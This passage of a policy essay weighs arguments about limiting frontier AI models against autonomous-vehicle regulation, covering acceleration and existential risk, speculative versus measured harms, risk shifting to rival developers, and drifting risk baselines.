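Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that slowing technology down to avoid extinction usually backfires. In their basic model, the danger depends on which technologies exist. If a stage of development carries a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe and lasts 50 years, the total chance is about 5%. Passing through it twice as fast reduces this to about 2.5%, whereas stopping there forever would make a catastrophe inevitable. Cumulative risk is

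∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA,

where A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly danger at that level and Ȧ is the speed of progress. Greater speed lowers the total, provided that later technology eventually becomes safe.

Wealth may reduce the danger, because richer people are willing to give up more consumption for protection. The danger could then rise and then fall as an economy grows. A newer version of the paper, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

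Speed has no such advantage if the danger comes from the act of developing a technology. If each of ten experiments has a fixed chance of ending the world, doing them sooner doesn't change the total risk, and never doing them is safest. Doing them faster could also raise the risk. If one experiment a year carries a 0.1% risk and the yearly risk rises with the square of the number of experiments that year, ten experiments carry a total risk of about 1% when spread over ten years and about 2% when spread over five. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth raises the risk in cases like this.

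Their basic result also requires every relevant technology to speed up together. In one of their examples, safeguards improve on a fixed timetable while a dangerous technology accelerates, and this can lower the chance of survival from 13.5% to zero.

A frontier limit would hold back certain models without stopping progress elsewhere, though it might slow fields that depend on those models. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) likewise suggests that several years of selective development could be valuable if transformative AI is near. The acceleration argument is therefore a better reason to reject a permanent halt to technology than to reject a limit on dangerous models. It concerns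 extinction and equally permanent losses, so it offers little guidance on disasters that kill thousands.

### Speculative and measured harm

Road deaths are documented, while an AI catastrophe is a forecast. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues that only short-term consequences are reasonably predictable, so governments should be deeply reluctant to impose large, concrete harms for speculative benefits that might take billions of years to fully arrive.

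That objection is reasonable against arguments about distant generations, but weaker against a danger to people alive today, which Hubinger expects within a decade if it comes. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects putting "speculative risk" in its own category and then giving it low priority. The benefits of frontier AI are partly speculative too. Waymo's crash record has been measured, but nobody has observed 10% growth from AI or a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Someone who trusts only measured effects has a better case for loosening vehicle limits than for leaving frontier models alone.

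A regulator could give unverified forecasts less weight instead of ignoring them. Dividing Hubinger's estimate by 100 would leave a 0.01% yearly chance of extinction, or 800,000 expected deaths a year, which is 80 times the vehicle total. For a forecast of one disaster every ten years that kills 1,000 people, the same discount would reduce expected deaths from 100 a year to one. The objection therefore matters more for smaller disasters. Regulators can also learn from a small disaster and tighten the limit afterwards.

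### If the risk moves elsewhere

A strict limit might shift development to a less careful company or country. Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Suppose a limit leads a developer to withhold a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and this creates a 60% chance that a rival will release a similar model with a 2% chance. The limit would then raise the overall risk from 1% to 1.2%. If the chance of the rival's release were 40%, the limit would lower the risk to 0.8%.

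This calculation should count only the releases that the limit causes. If the rival would have released its model anyway, withholding the first model still removes that model's entire 1%.

Strict vehicle rules also shift risk, because people who cannot take a robotaxi travel with a human driver instead. If this counts against vehicle limits, then what would replace a forbidden frontier model matters too. The evidence is much better for vehicles, though, because researchers know how often human drivers crash but can only guess how a rival developer would respond.

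The objection is strongest against a single country's limit on extinction risk, since a model released abroad could kill everyone at home too. It is a better reason to make the limit international, with ways to check that others comply, than to tolerate a higher risk. A national limit is more useful against some smaller disasters, because a country can control how its own hospitals and power grids use AI whatever other countries do.

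### A baseline that moves

Developers may also object that withholding a new model achieves little if similar models are already available. This is sometimes right, because if people can already download a dangerous model, blocking a safer one may only leave them using the first.

But this comparison is the slippery slope that Raman and colleagues warn about. If every new model may be 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one on the market, the permitted risk more than doubles after 15 releases and is over ten times as high after 48. For vehicles, the baseline risk has recently fallen. Skeptic reports an early estimate of 36,640 American road deaths in 2025, down from 39,254 in 2024. If people drove equally far in both years, a vehicle that only just matched human drivers in 2024 would have been about 7% too dangerous a year later. Comparing new products with existing ones can therefore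 tighten the limit on vehicles but loosen it on frontier models if each release is allowed to be slightly more dangerous.

Besides capping the industry's total risk, a regulator could compare new models with those available on a fixed date. This would also fit ordinary risk management, in which organisations judge a risk against criteria they set beforehand, as Ziosi and colleagues explain. The regulator could still let a safer model replace a more dangerous one, as long as the total risk fell.

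A drifting baseline is a greater problem for extinction than for smaller disasters. If disasters that killed thousands became more common, regulators would see the death toll rise and could respond, but the chance of extinction could rise a hundredfold without changing the death toll.
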